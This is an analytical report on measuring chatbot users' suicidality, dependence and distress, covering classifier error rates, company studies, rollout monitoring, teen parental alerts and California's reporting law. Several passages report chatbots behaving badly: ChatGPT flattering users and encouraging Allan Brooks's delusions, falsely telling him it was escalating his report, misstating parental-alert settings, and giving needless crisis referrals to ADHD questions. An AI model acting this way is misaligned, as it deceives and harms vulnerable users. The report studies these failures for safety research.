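Counting users with at least one flagged message can exaggerate the risk among heavy users, because people who write more have more chances to be wrongly flagged. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags one in 10,000 harmless messages as suicidal. Each week, it will wrongly flag about 0.1% of people who send 10 harmless messages and about 1% of people who send 100. Heavy users would then look ten times as likely to be suicidal even if nobody was. Testing the classifier on whole weeks of messages from light and heavy users would reveal the problem.

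We also can't work out from a weekly rate how many people are affected in a year. A rate of 0.15% a week could mean anything from 0.15% of users a year, if the same people showed suicidal signs every week, to nearly 8%, if they were different people each week. To find out, the company has to follow the same accounts over time.

### When most flags are wrong

Suppose that 0.15% of a million users really show signs of suicidal intent, and that the classifier has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99.5%.

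| | Signs present | No signs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,350 | 4,993 | 6,343 |
| Not flagged | 150 | 993,507 | 993,657 |
| Total | 1,500 | 998,500 | 1,000,000 |

The classifier flags 0.63% of users, more than four times the true rate. Its *positive predictive value*, the share of flags that are correct, is 1,350 ÷ 6,343, or about one in five. As with the cut-off on a dependence scale, most flags are wrong because true cases are rare.

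If the company knows its error rates, it can recover the true figure:

true rate = (raw rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Here the estimated true rate is (0.00634 + 0.995 − 1) ÷ (0.90 + 0.995 − 1), or 0.15%. But this estimate depends heavily on the specificity. With the same raw rate, a specificity of 99.4% implies a true rate of about 0.04%, and 99.6% implies about 0.26%. For a chatbot with 800 million weekly users, those rates correspond to about 300,000 and 2.1 million people. At 99.3% the formula gives a negative rate, so the company would know that it had the specificity wrong.

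To estimate specificity to within 0.1 percentage points, clinicians would have to label about 19,000 users who show no signs of risk. Those users' conversations must also resemble the ones the classifier will screen in practice, because a classifier that performs well on last year's English conversations may do worse on Portuguese ones, or in a month when a popular television series features a suicide.

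Having clinicians check a sample of flagged users is more efficient. If they reviewed 1,000 flagged users and confirmed 213, the company could multiply the raw rate of 0.63% by 21.3%, then divide by the sensitivity of 90%. The result is again 0.15%, with a margin of error of only about 0.02 percentage points from sampling the flags.

That method still requires the classifier's sensitivity, which is hard to measure because missed cases are rare among unflagged users. In the example, about one unflagged user in 6,600 is a missed case, so a random sample would contain almost none. Clinicians can instead review users whom the classifier nearly flagged, or people who reported suicidal thoughts in a survey. If the sensitivity turned out to be 60%, the estimate would rise from 0.15% to about 0.23%.

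Outsiders can look for missed cases by setting up test accounts whose contents they know. For the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new teenage accounts linked to a parent's, and no parent account received an alert. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Reuters report, OpenAI replied that alerts can take hours to activate after linking, so most of the tests may have ended too early. The testers responded that some accounts had been linked long enough. Such a test covers every step from detection to notification, so a missing alert doesn't prove that the classifier missed the message.

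### How far to trust OpenAI's figures

OpenAI did not publish a sensitivity or specificity with its October 2025 rates, or say whether it had corrected them for classifier errors. It did acknowledge that catching a useful share of real cases meant accepting some false positives, as with a medical test for a rare disease. If 0.15% is an uncorrected count, the 1.2 million figure includes some people who were not suicidal and misses some who were. The figures are good evidence that such conversations happen on a very large scale, but they can't support fine comparisons, such as whether suicidal signs are two or three times as common as signs of psychosis.

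OpenAI's category of "heightened emotional attachment" only partly matches dependence. The taxonomy looks for signs of exclusive attachment at the expense of relationships, wellbeing or obligations, which overlaps with neglect of other parts of life. But it may miss users like the invented student Priya, who has quit three times and returned within a day, if they never mention this to the chatbot. It could also include users who express strong attachment but haven't lost control.

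A year later, OpenAI's first report on teenage users found that they spent under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average, and that fewer than 2% used it for more than three hours at a stretch (Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026)). The average reveals little about the heaviest users, who are the most likely to resemble Owen. According to 凤凰网, OpenAI also reported that in nearly half of the teenage conversations with a break reminder, the user paused or stopped within five minutes. Many would have stopped anyway, so OpenAI would have to withhold the reminder from a random group to find out whether it works.

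Trends are easier to estimate than levels, because a constant error affects every measurement equally. But the definitions and classifier must stay the same throughout. OpenAI has warned that its future measurements may not be comparable with past ones. When a company changes its taxonomy, it should run the old and new versions on the same sample and publish both results.

### Heavy voice users and 25 classifiers

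OpenAI had already studied the emotional content of conversations in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, released alongside the four-week randomised trial with MIT. The researchers wrote instructions for 25 language-model classifiers in two tiers. Five tested whole conversations for loneliness, vulnerability, problematic use, low self-esteem and possible dependence. If any of these were detected, the relevant ones among 20 narrower classifiers tested for specific signs, such as the user seeking support or the chatbot using a pet name.

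The team ran the classifiers on more than 3 million conversations. It was most interested in people who used Advanced Voice Mode, which lets users speak with ChatGPT in real time. Anyone who ranked among the top 1,000 users by voice messages on any day joined the heavy-use group and stayed in it. The team then followed about 6,000 of these people, whose conversations were mostly in English, for up to three months.

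Even in this group, most people rarely or never set off most of the classifiers, but some people in the top tenth did so in more than half of their conversations. An average over all users would therefore have shown almost nothing. Over time, rates stayed flat or fell for most people and rose for a small number. Some rates may have fallen because people entered the group on a day of exceptional use, which more ordinary days were likely to follow.

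The survey that OpenAI linked to these accounts provides a partial check on the classifiers. Among about 400 people with both survey and account data, those who considered ChatGPT a friend triggered the main classifiers more often. This suggests the classifiers detect something real, but they haven't been compared with clinical interviews, and the researchers tested them on only a small set of internal examples. The researchers flagged a conversation if any part of it met the definition, which makes false positives more likely in long conversations, but they adjusted for this in a separate analysis. They say the results describe groups of users and are not precise readings of individual conversations.

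In an earlier sample of nearly 400,000 conversations, most classifiers flagged voice conversations three to ten times as often as text ones. The randomised trial did not clearly reproduce this difference, which may exist because people who want an emotional conversation choose to speak. Researchers also couldn't tell from the logs why some users' messages became more emotional over time. The cause might be how ChatGPT replied, or an event in the user's life, such as a divorce.

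### Anthropic's studies of Claude

Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) covers about 4.5 million conversations from April 2025. Anthropic found that 2.9% were *affective*, meaning personal exchanges in which people sought advice, coaching, counselling, companionship or roleplay for emotional or psychological reasons. Companionship and roleplay together made up less than 0.5% of all conversations.

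Anthropic needed several attempts to define its conversation categories. Its *Appendix to “How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship”* (2025) describes two pilots in which the coaching and counselling categories included many writing tasks, such as advertisements for coaching businesses and sample assessment reports. The team excluded these tasks and merged psychotherapy with counselling because the two overlapped. Three people then labelled 100 conversations that users had agreed to share, and the classifier matched their labels for the type of conversation 84% of the time. That is adequate for a broad category, but 100 conversations are far too few to test a classifier for something that occurs in one in 700 users.

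The 2.9% is the share of conversations that were affective, and the share of users who had such conversations could be much higher. If everyone had ten conversations a week and the affective ones were spread at random, about a quarter of users would have at least one that week. If the affective ones all came from people who had no other kind, the figure would be 2.9%. Anthropic did not analyse individual users over time, and its sample contained barely more than one affective conversation per person, so it could not study dependence.

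Anthropic found that people's language became slightly more positive during supportive conversations. This is weak evidence of benefit, since people tend to describe a problem first and discuss it more calmly later. Anthropic also instructed the classifier that scored the language to ignore the subject and rate only the expressed feeling. The instructions include "I feel such peace thinking about death" as an example of a positive message, though a clinician might find it more alarming than an angry one.

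In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025 for *disempowerment potential*, the risk that a conversation distorts a person's beliefs, replaces their value judgements or takes over decisions that should reflect their values. They also rated users' attachment, dependency and vulnerability, and whether users treated the AI as an authority. Every rating ran from none to severe. Severe dependency, for example, meant the user could not function without the AI.

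| Finding | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort beliefs | 0.076% |
| Signs that a user had adopted or acted on distorted beliefs | 0.048% |
| Signs that a user had taken actions against their own values | 0.018% |
| Severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis | About 0.3% |

In some of the severe cases, Claude confirmed users' beliefs that they were under surveillance or had a divine identity. But the category also includes fabricated information, so 0.076% is not a rate of psychosis. The vulnerability figure is also not comparable with OpenAI's 0.15%, which counts users and covers only signs of suicidality.

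The validation does not rule out errors in the severe rates. The first-stage screen missed slightly more than 10% of relevant conversations. In the next stage, over 95% of the classifier's ratings fell within one level of a human's, but this is a lenient test, because a classifier that rated every conversation "mild" would pass it unless the true rating was severe. If moderate cases were ten times as common as severe ones, mislabelling 5% of the moderate cases as severe would inflate the severe rate by half.

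The overall rate also depends on the mix of topics. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential, compared with under 1% in software development, which made up about 40% of traffic. If programmers doubled their use, the overall rate would fall even if conversations about relationships were no safer. Companies should therefore publish rates by topic as well as overall.

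In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, moderate or severe disempowerment potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues couldn't determine why, since the kinds of people who leave ratings may have changed. Users rated conversations with this level of potential more favorably than average, so a company can't rely on ratings or complaints to find them.

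### What logs leave out

Owen's logs would show that he talks to a chatbot at noon after a night shift, but not his sister's unanswered calls or the shifts he missed, unless he mentioned them. The logs also leave out conversations on other apps, so someone who seems to have recovered may be discussing the same problems on another app.

Many people in distress never say so, and changes to the chatbot can alter how many do. Suppose 1,000 users are suicidal and 400 of them tell the chatbot. If a new version responds with a stiff paragraph about helplines, only 300 might tell it the next month. The measured rate would fall by a quarter even though the number of suicidal users hadn't changed. A warmer version could similarly raise the rate, and a regulator might mistake the increase for harm.

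The most serious gap in conversation logs is that they don't show why people leave. An account may become inactive because its owner has recovered, deleted the app, gone into hospital or died, and the log looks the same in each case.

But a log can also contain things a person has told no one else. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old who told a chatbot about her suicidal thoughts before her death but did not tell her therapist, her parents or her best friend. Researchers would have needed her logs to learn of those thoughts, because medical notes and interviews with relatives would have missed them, and they would have needed another source to learn that she had died.

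### Signs, replies and outcomes

OpenAI also estimated in its announcement that an updated model gave 65% to 80% fewer replies that fell short of the company's standards in sensitive conversations. Unlike the prevalence figures, this estimate measures how well ChatGPT replies, not how many users are in crisis.

Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 replies and agreed 71% to 77% of the time on whether a reply was desirable. They did not judge whether users were suicidal, so we can't use their agreement to judge the accuracy of the 0.15% figure either. The agreement is also modest, since two clinicians approving replies at random would agree 50% of the time if each approved half of them, and 68% of the time if each approved 80%.

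Scores for a model's replies depend heavily on whether it is tested on single messages or longer conversations. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately 98.6% of the time to single messages that showed a clear risk of suicide or self-harm, but 86% of the time in longer conversations. The older Opus 4.1 scored 97.2% on single messages and only 56% in longer conversations, a weakness that was barely visible in the single-message results.

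These scores can't be multiplied by the number of users at risk, because OpenAI chose test conversations that models were likely to fail on. The updated model met the company's standards 91% of the time on difficult suicide and self-harm conversations. It would be wrong to apply the other 9% to 1.2 million people and estimate 108,000 poor replies a week. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which compares the August and October versions of the model, also evaluates replies.

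Neither kind of figure shows what happened to users afterwards. Nearly 1,400 users would be expected to die by suicide each week. Even if all of them had shown signs in ChatGPT that week, they would be only about one in 900 of the 1.2 million users who did. Researchers need the linked health records described in the previous section to find out whether better replies prevent any of these deaths.

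### Analysis without human readers

People tell chatbots things that they would not want an employee to read, so OpenAI and Anthropic automated their research. In OpenAI's voice study, the classifiers stored only labels, which the researchers linked to internal account numbers. Anthropic used a tool that *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) introduced. A language model describes each relevant conversation, software groups similar descriptions, and a model summarises each group, leaving out identifying details. Researchers read the summaries and totals instead of the conversations.

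This protects users but makes errors harder to find. Anthropic checked its classifiers on conversations that people had chosen to share, for example by submitting feedback, and these people may write differently from someone in crisis. Grouping also works best for common patterns. If three people have the same unusual delusion, a summary of their conversations might identify them, and making it broad enough to hide them might remove the detail that a psychiatrist needs.

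Outside researchers can use the same approach. In a 2026 pilot, Anthropic let partner organisations run their own analyses on conversations from April and May, and its staff reviewed every group summary before sharing it. The partners could ask questions that Anthropic might not have asked, but they depended on it to supply the conversations and review the summaries.

A company that runs privacy-preserving studies may still have employees read its users' conversations. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a very small team that reviews disturbing messages for safety and can't keep up with them.

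A company could ask a random sample of users to let independent clinicians read their chats for research. If 100,000 agreed, the classifier in the earlier example would flag about 634 of them in a week, few enough for clinicians to review every one. A short questionnaire for all 100,000 would help find people whose distress never appeared in their messages. The company should also compare how often the classifier flags users who agreed and users who refused.

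## A monitoring programme for developers

A developer can randomly assign users to a new version of its chatbot and see how everyone then uses it. Outside researchers can rarely do either. But developers may not use these abilities to look for harm. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* that in early 2025 OpenAI's investigators searched for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not yet for self-harm or psychological distress.

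The programme proposed here follows one version of a chatbot from testing to retirement. Some developers already do parts of it.

### Before release

Simulated conversations are a good place to start because they expose nobody to the new version. A language model plays a user with a set history, such as a widower who gradually stops mentioning his friends. It exchanges several hundred messages with the chatbot over many sessions, with memory switched on. Clinicians then grade a sample of the replies without knowing which version produced them.

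The conversations need to be long because small risks add up. If each reply has an independent 1% chance of being harmful, a conversation with 100 replies has a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of containing at least one harmful reply. The conversations should also include problems that build up without an explicit mention of suicide. Common Sense Media's *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (2025) rated using chatbots for this support an unacceptable risk for teenagers, even though chatbots had improved at handling explicit suicide and self-harm content. Nina Vasan, a psychiatrist who helped test GPT-5, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the model gave good advice but missed harmful patterns over longer conversations.

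In October 2025 OpenAI added emotional reliance to its standard pre-release tests, and estimated that its latest models were over 95% reliable in difficult long conversations about self-harm. It later gave ChatGPT summaries of safety-related context. OpenAI reports that these summaries improved safe responses in suicide and self-harm cases by 39% on one model, and that in ordinary chats users had no meaningful preference between responses with and without them.

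If 300 simulated conversations produce no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as 1%, or 10,000 bad conversations in every million. Simulated users also can't become dependent, so the developer needs a short trial with people as well. It could assign 1,500 paid volunteers to each version for four weeks, oversample lonely people, and ask participants every week how much they like the AI, how sad they would be to part with it, and whether they show signs of dependence. That is about enough people to detect the early warning pattern that Kirk and colleagues found, though four weeks is too short to detect most dependence.

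The developer should write down in advance which results would stop the release and who has the authority to stop it. Otherwise colleagues can always find a reason to wait for better evidence. MIT Media Lab's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* describes how safety researchers took one practical idea from the study of ChatGPT users, nudging people in very long sessions to take a break. Some colleagues thought the study was too small and not rigorous enough, and nothing came of the idea for months.

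### Releasing an update in stages

In a *staged rollout*, the developer might give an update to 1% of users for a week, 10% for the next four weeks, then 50% and finally 90%. The other 10%, the *holdout group*, are chosen at random and keep the old version for at least 12 weeks. Exams, holidays and news stories about chatbots affect both groups alike, so the developer can attribute a difference in reliance between them to the update.

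The developer should assign whole accounts, not single conversations, to each version and keep counting people who leave, as in an intention-to-treat analysis. Both groups should get urgent safety fixes. If the old version turns out to be dangerous, the comparison has to end.

Without a holdout group, evaluators can easily mistake a change in the model for the effect of a new feature. In August 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, a set of protections for accounts that appear to belong to 13- to 17-year-olds. For the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), testers ran the same prompts before and after the launch, more than 4,000 in all. The institute acknowledges that any change in the underlying model over the summer would look like an effect of the protections. OpenAI introduced the protections gradually, so if it chose the order of accounts at random, it could use its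 own data to separate the two effects.

Comparing each update only with the one before can miss a slow drift. Ten updates that each raise dependence by 0.2 percentage points would all pass a limit of 0.5 points, but together they would add 2 points. Developers should therefore keep a small random group of users on one version for a year, as long as that version remains safe.

### A panel of users, and logs for everyone else

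Logs don't record things such as loneliness, contact with family and why people stop using the chatbot, so the developer needs to survey a panel of users. OpenAI's 2025 study analysed survey responses from more than 4,000 users, which shows that recruiting inside the product is practical, but panel members have to answer more than once.

A large developer could recruit 20,000 users at random. They would agree separately to answer questions and to let researchers link the answers to their logs. Every three months they would answer the three UCLA loneliness items, two questions about contact with friends and family, and three about behavioural signs of dependence, which would take about two minutes. They would also give an email address or phone number so that researchers could follow them for at least a year, and for a further year if they leave. A university could hold the linked data and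 give the developer only totals.

Researchers should split the panel evenly between the old and new versions, because a 10% holdout would leave only 2,000 members on the old version. With 10,000 members on each, they could reliably detect a rise in dependence from 3% to about 3.7%.

Logs cover the other users. The developer should report the log data by age and by risk group, such as people who often have long sessions at night or who have an earlier crisis flag. It should also record each user's settings, because two people on the same version may get quite different replies. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* shows that teenagers can turn up the chatbot's warmth and enthusiasm.

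Registered ages are unreliable, and software that estimates age may not correct them. The institute's testers opened accounts with a stated age of 19 and, over seven days, sent about 1,000 prompts on subjects such as puberty, locker combinations and middle-school coursework. ChatGPT acknowledged that the user was 13 but never switched on the teen mode. Figures for under-18s will therefore miss some teenagers, so the panel should ask its members their age again in private.

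### A channel for reports of harm

Drug companies collect reports of suspected side effects, sort them by severity and look for unexpected clusters. A chatbot developer could do the same with reports from users, former users, relatives and clinicians. The developer should ask what happened, when, on which version, and what else was going on, including illness, lost sleep and drugs, and should request permission to read the relevant chats. Within a day, staff would read every report of a death, suicide attempt, hospital stay or psychotic episode. Two assessors would then separately judge whether the chatbot's contribution was unlikely, possible or probable.

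The reporting form has to be separate from the conversation. Adler (2025), in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, analysed the transcripts of Allan Brooks's conversations with ChatGPT, which for nearly a month had encouraged his delusions of saving the world. When Brooks tried to report this through the chatbot, it falsely told him that it was escalating the conversation for review by OpenAI. A chatbot should give the user a link to the form, and the reporting system should send a receipt.

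Reports can show that one kind of problem makes up a growing share of complaints, but they can't give a rate of harm, because nobody knows how many cases go unreported. Suppose 50 of 2,000 reports about older versions mention delusions (2.5%), compared with 30 of 400 about the new one (7.5%), so the share has tripled. Drug safety teams often treat a doubling as a signal worth investigating if there are at least three cases and the difference passes a statistical test. A newspaper story about delusions could produce the same pattern, so the next step is to read the cases.

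Many users won't report a problem because they don't notice it. OpenAI has used AI judges to look for failures across millions of conversations, and some of the failures they found seemed imperceptible to the users.

### Eight indicators

All the thresholds below are proposals. Nobody has tested them, and a developer should revise them after a year of data.

| Indicator | Source | Frequency | Proposed trigger | Action |
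|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful replies in long conversations | Simulated users, clinicians' grades | Before each release | Failure rate 2 points above the current version's | Hold the release |
| Dependence, at least one sign | Panel | 4 and 12 weeks after release, then every three months | 0.5 points above the old version, beyond the margin of error | Stop the rollout and restore the old version |
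| Contact with friends and family | Panel | Every three months | 0.1 SD below the old version | Interview members, test a changed version |
| Lasting loneliness | Panel | Every three months | 0.1 SD above the old version | The same |
| Night sessions over two hours | Logs | Weekly | 10% more than in the holdout group | Ask panel members about sleep |
| Signs of exclusive attachment | Classifier | Weekly | 20% more than in the holdout group | Clinicians check a sample |
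| Serious adverse events | Reports of harm | Daily | Any death or hospital stay, or a doubled share of one problem | Review within a day |
| Urgent messages that reach a reviewer within 15 minutes | Test accounts and response records | Weekly | Under 95% | Add staff, repair the system |

Comparing the five panel and log indicators across eight groups of users gives 40 comparisons, about two of which would look significant by chance even if the update had changed nothing. Therefore only one indicator, dependence across the whole panel, stops a rollout by itself, and the other four start an investigation.

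### An update that raises retention and dependence

In April 2025 OpenAI tested several updates to GPT-4o by giving them to different groups of users. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, users preferred the replies of a version called HH and were more likely to return to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH flattered people and was too eager to keep them talking. OpenAI released HH on 25 April without a finished test for sycophancy. Two days later, after users complained, it decided to withdraw the update. It went back to a March version that was also sycophantic. OpenAI concluded that it had given too much weight in training to exchanges that users liked.

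The following invented case shows what a panel could add. A developer with 20 million weekly users releases a warmer version that remembers more personal details, and randomly assigns 10,000 panel members to each version. After four weeks, dependence is 0.3 points higher with the new version, which is within the margin of error, so the rollout continues. These are the results after 12 weeks:

| | Old version | New version | Difference |
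|---|---|---|---|
| Still using the chatbot | 60% | 66% | +6 points |
| Average rating of replies, out of 10 | 7.4 | 7.8 | +0.4 |
| Dependent, all members | 3.0% | 4.2% | +1.2 points |
| Dependent, the loneliest fifth at the start | 6.0% | 10.0% | +4.0 points |
| Dependent, everyone else | 2.25% | 2.75% | +0.5 points |

The update made one more person dependent for every 83 who received it (1 ÷ 0.012), although it is a success on retention and ratings alone. Across 20 million users, that would be 240,000 more dependent people, with a plausible range of about 140,000 to 340,000. Two thirds of the extra cases are among the loneliest fifth of users.

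Higher retention explains only 30 of the 120 additional cases of dependence. Among people still using the old version, 300 of 6,000 are dependent, or 5%. At that rate, the 600 extra people who stayed with the new version would add 30 cases. Those 30 also count as an effect of the update, because it is the reason the extra people stayed.

The rise exceeds the proposed limit of 0.5 points, so the developer restores the old version and explains the change to users. It then tests warmth and memory separately in a new trial, since one of them may account for most of the harm. Switching off the new features only for lonely users would require the developer to work out who is lonely, including among people who never agreed to join a panel.

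### Responding to someone in danger

Panels and trials take months, but a user who has written a suicide plan may need help within minutes. Detection begins with a classifier, but most of its flags will be wrong, so a person has to check each one before the developer alerts anyone outside the conversation.

Having people review every flagged user would take far more staff than OpenAI seems to have had. The team described in the Pulitzer Center report was tiny and could not keep up. Spending five minutes on each of the 1.2 million weekly users with signs of suicidal planning would take 100,000 hours, or about 3,300 people reading for 30 hours a week, and false flags would add to that. Reviewers can realistically take only the most urgent cases, such as those that mention a method and a time. For the others, the chatbot has to ask whether the person is safe and guide them towards help, and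 clinicians can check a sample of these conversations later.

A reviewer who sees immediate danger needs somebody to contact. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) announced a feature that lets adults choose a trusted contact. Owen, the night worker, could name his sister. Developers should invite people to choose a contact while they are well, and ask the contact to agree. Someone determined to hide suicidal thoughts may still name nobody. Sophie Rottenberg, whose death NPR described, kept hers from her therapist. Users who name nobody should be able to choose a call from a crisis counsellor instead.

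For teenagers, the contact is usually a parent. Better Internet for Kids (2026), a European online safety service, reports that parents receive alerts by default once their account is linked to their teenager's. According to OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025), trained reviewers are involved before an alert goes out, and parents can't read their teenager's chats by default. The teenager must agree to the link and can remove it, though OpenAI then tells the parent.

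Alerting a parent can be dangerous. In one test by the Youth AI Safety Institute, a fictional teenager who lived with her abusive father said he would kill her if ChatGPT contacted him. Reviewers need to read enough of the conversation to notice such a danger, and should be able to contact another adult or a child protection service instead.

The police are a last resort, because a visit from officers can frighten somebody in crisis and keep them from ever confiding again. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* said that the company might refer imminent threats to others to the police, but was not referring cases of self-harm, to respect users' privacy. Therapists, LAist notes, must intervene when a client is at immediate risk. OpenAI has since made an exception for children, and might contact the police if a child is in danger and the parents can't be reached, according to MindSite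 News' *OpenAI launches parental safety controls for ChatGPT after a teen’s death*.

### What the tests of teenage accounts found

The institute's new test accounts, which produced no alerts, belonged to four invented teenagers in crisis, and their conversations lasted from under five minutes to an hour. OpenAI's own target for an alert is one hour. In separate tests that ran for weeks, parents' accounts received four alerts:

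| | Prompts that warranted crisis help | Alerts | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the teen mode | 541 | 2 | Three hours and three days |
| After it | 251 | 2 | Each within the hour |

The institute infers that alerts depend more on an account's history than on the severity of a message. OpenAI attributes the missing alerts to a delay of about three hours after linking. The older accounts had longer histories and had also been linked for longer, so comparing them with new accounts can't separate the two explanations. However, the institute found that some new accounts had been linked for more than three hours and still produced no alert, which supports its explanation. Linking new accounts, waiting a day and then sending one explicit message would show which explanation is right.

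Whichever explanation is right, families have a gap in protection that they may not know about. *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds* (Dupré, 2026) quotes Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media, the institute's parent organisation, who expects parents to conclude from the announcements that the chatbot will tell them if their child is in trouble. A parent who believes that may watch less closely. The alerts also did not include the time of the conversation that triggered them. On one linked account, ChatGPT told the user it would not contact parents, although alerts were switched on.

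Faster responses are possible. Common Sense Media's *Some AI Mental Health Apps Are Actively Harmful for Teens* (2026) rated one popular therapy app an unacceptable risk but also identified a safer design. Common Sense Media reports that in its tests of mental health apps made for teenagers, explicit disclosures led to a phone call to a parent or guardian within 15 minutes. Those apps have far fewer users than ChatGPT.

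### Gaming, over-flagging and surveillance

A developer can improve a metric without making users safer. Psychiatrists judged that 201 test prompts warranted crisis help. After the teen mode launched, the share of ChatGPT's replies to these prompts that named a hotline fell from 33% to 23%, while the share that encouraged the user to talk to a trusted adult rose from 87% to 94%. Someone who chose the measure after seeing these results could report either progress or decline.

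The choice of denominator also matters. OpenAI's figure for teenagers who paused after a break reminder covers only conversations in which a reminder appeared. In nearly 2,000 prompts, the institute's testers saw only two reminders, both in single chats of more than 150 messages. They saw none in three-hour sessions spread over several chats. The figure could therefore leave out teenagers who talk for hours but keep opening new chats.

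Training a chatbot to score well on a classifier can teach it to avoid the phrases the classifier detects while still encouraging people to rely on it. Developers should therefore keep the panel's answers and some of the test conversations out of training. The people responsible for growth also shouldn't control the indicators. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT circulated a goal of raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

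Too many crisis referrals can also do harm. Experts judged that none of the institute's 30 prompts about ADHD needed a crisis resource, but ChatGPT gave one in response to 27 of them. Teenagers who constantly see these referrals may stop reading them, and adults may stop confiding or move to an app with fewer safeguards. The panel can ask members whether they have held something back because of who might read it. Developers can also randomly vary the wording of responses to low-risk messages and see which users stay and accept help. They should not run other experiments during crises. During one simulated psychotic episode, ChatGPT asked the tester to choose between two responses to help evaluate a new version.

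Users have some reason to worry about who reads their messages. Cox (2026) reports in *Inside ‘Project Lily’* that people read ChatGPT prompts to improve OpenAI's models, and that some of these prompts contain sensitive personal information. Safety review has a better justification than product improvement, but users can't be expected to trust it if the same staff and files are used for both. A developer should separate the two, record every time a reviewer opens a chat, and publish the number of alerts and police referrals. It should also explain in plain words, before users confide anything, what would lead a human to read the conversation.

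### What a small firm can afford

Paying 20,000 panel members $2 for each of five questionnaires a year would cost $200,000 before staff time. The developer of a companion app with 50,000 users could not afford that or recruit so many people. With 1,000 members on each version of the app, the developer could reliably detect a rise in dependence from 3% only if the new rate reached about 5.5%.

Small firms could pool their panels if they asked the same questions. They could compare average dependence scores instead of yes-or-no classifications, since averages usually reveal smaller changes. They could also share simulated users and safety software. OpenAI helped found ROOST, a nonprofit that works on accessible safety tools for technology platforms. A reasonable minimum for any firm is long simulated conversations, staged releases, a form for reporting harm, and a contract with a crisis service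 that can respond at night. A firm that can't pay for these shouldn't market its chatbot for emotional support.

### Retiring a companion

Replacing a chatbot can distress people even when the new one is safer, as the switch from GPT-4o to GPT-5 showed. A developer that retires a companion should give at least 90 days' notice, again a proposed figure, so that people have time to save their conversations, say goodbye and arrange other support. It should stop accepting new users on the day it announces the closure, and keep the reporting form and crisis contacts open for three months after the closure. It should set aside funds for all this while it is solvent, because it won't be able to provide it otherwise if it runs out of money.

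A developer closing a companion knows the date before anyone else and can survey its panel before the announcement, which outside researchers usually can't. After the full notice period, it could close access for a randomly chosen tenth of users each week, so that support staff would face distressed users in ten smaller groups rather than all at once. Comparing users who had just lost the companion with those who still had it would show how much distress the loss caused. If the first groups fared badly, the developer could delay the remaining closures.

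## Reporting duties and outside checks

Even when a developer runs every check described above, outsiders learn about the chatbot's effects only if the developer publishes the results, a law compels disclosure, or researchers get the data another way. JCOTS counted 16 US states that had passed chatbot laws by the end of July 2026. Most of their common provisions concern how a chatbot must behave, such as disclosing that it isn't human, and few concern what a developer must measure.

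### What California will count

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship. Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Adam's Law*, expect that definition to include some general assistants. Operators must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. From July 2027 they must also report every year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, which will publish the data. The text of the law, the California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), limits the report to three items:

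- the number of crisis referral notifications issued in the previous calendar year
- protocols for detecting, removing and responding to users' suicidal thoughts
- protocols for stopping the chatbot from engaging with users about suicidal thoughts or actions

The report may contain only the items listed in the law, so it can't include the number of users or the number of people who received a referral. Operators must use "evidence-based methods" to measure suicidal ideation, but the law gives no guidance on which methods qualify, as the Daily Journal points out. The law also doesn't require operators to report the results.

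An earlier version of the bill would have been more informative. According to a California Legislature analysis, operators would have reported how often they detected suicidal ideation in users and how often the chatbot itself raised the subject. The second count would have measured the product's behaviour. That version also required regular independent audits.

The enacted report won't measure dependence or displacement. It won't show that Owen, the night worker, misses shifts and ignores his sister's calls. If he mentions suicidal thoughts on 12 nights and gets a referral each time, the referral total will rise by 12, just as it would if 12 people each got one.

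### Why a count of referrals is ambiguous

Suppose a chatbot has a million users in a year, and 10,000 of them express suicidal thoughts. Its classifier detects half of these people and wrongly flags 0.2% of everyone else. If each flagged person gets one referral, the operator reports 6,980 referrals. The next year, the number rises to about 10,000. The table gives four possible reasons for the increase.

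| What changed | Users | Suicidal users | Detected | Wrongly flagged | Referrals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (first year) | 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 50% | 0.2% | 6,980 |
| More distress | 1,000,000 | 16,000 | 50% | 0.2% | 9,968 |
| More users | 1,430,000 | 14,300 | 50% | 0.2% | 9,981 |
| Better detection | 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 80% | 0.2% | 9,980 |
| More false alarms | 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 50% | 0.5% | 9,950 |

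The reported numbers are almost identical whether detection improved, which is good news, or distress increased, which is bad. Publishing the number of users would show that growth is the cause in the third row. Telling the other three apart also requires the classifier's error rates. For example, in the row for better detection, the correction described for conversation logs gives (0.00998 − 0.002) ÷ (0.80 − 0.002), or 1%, the same true rate as in the first year.

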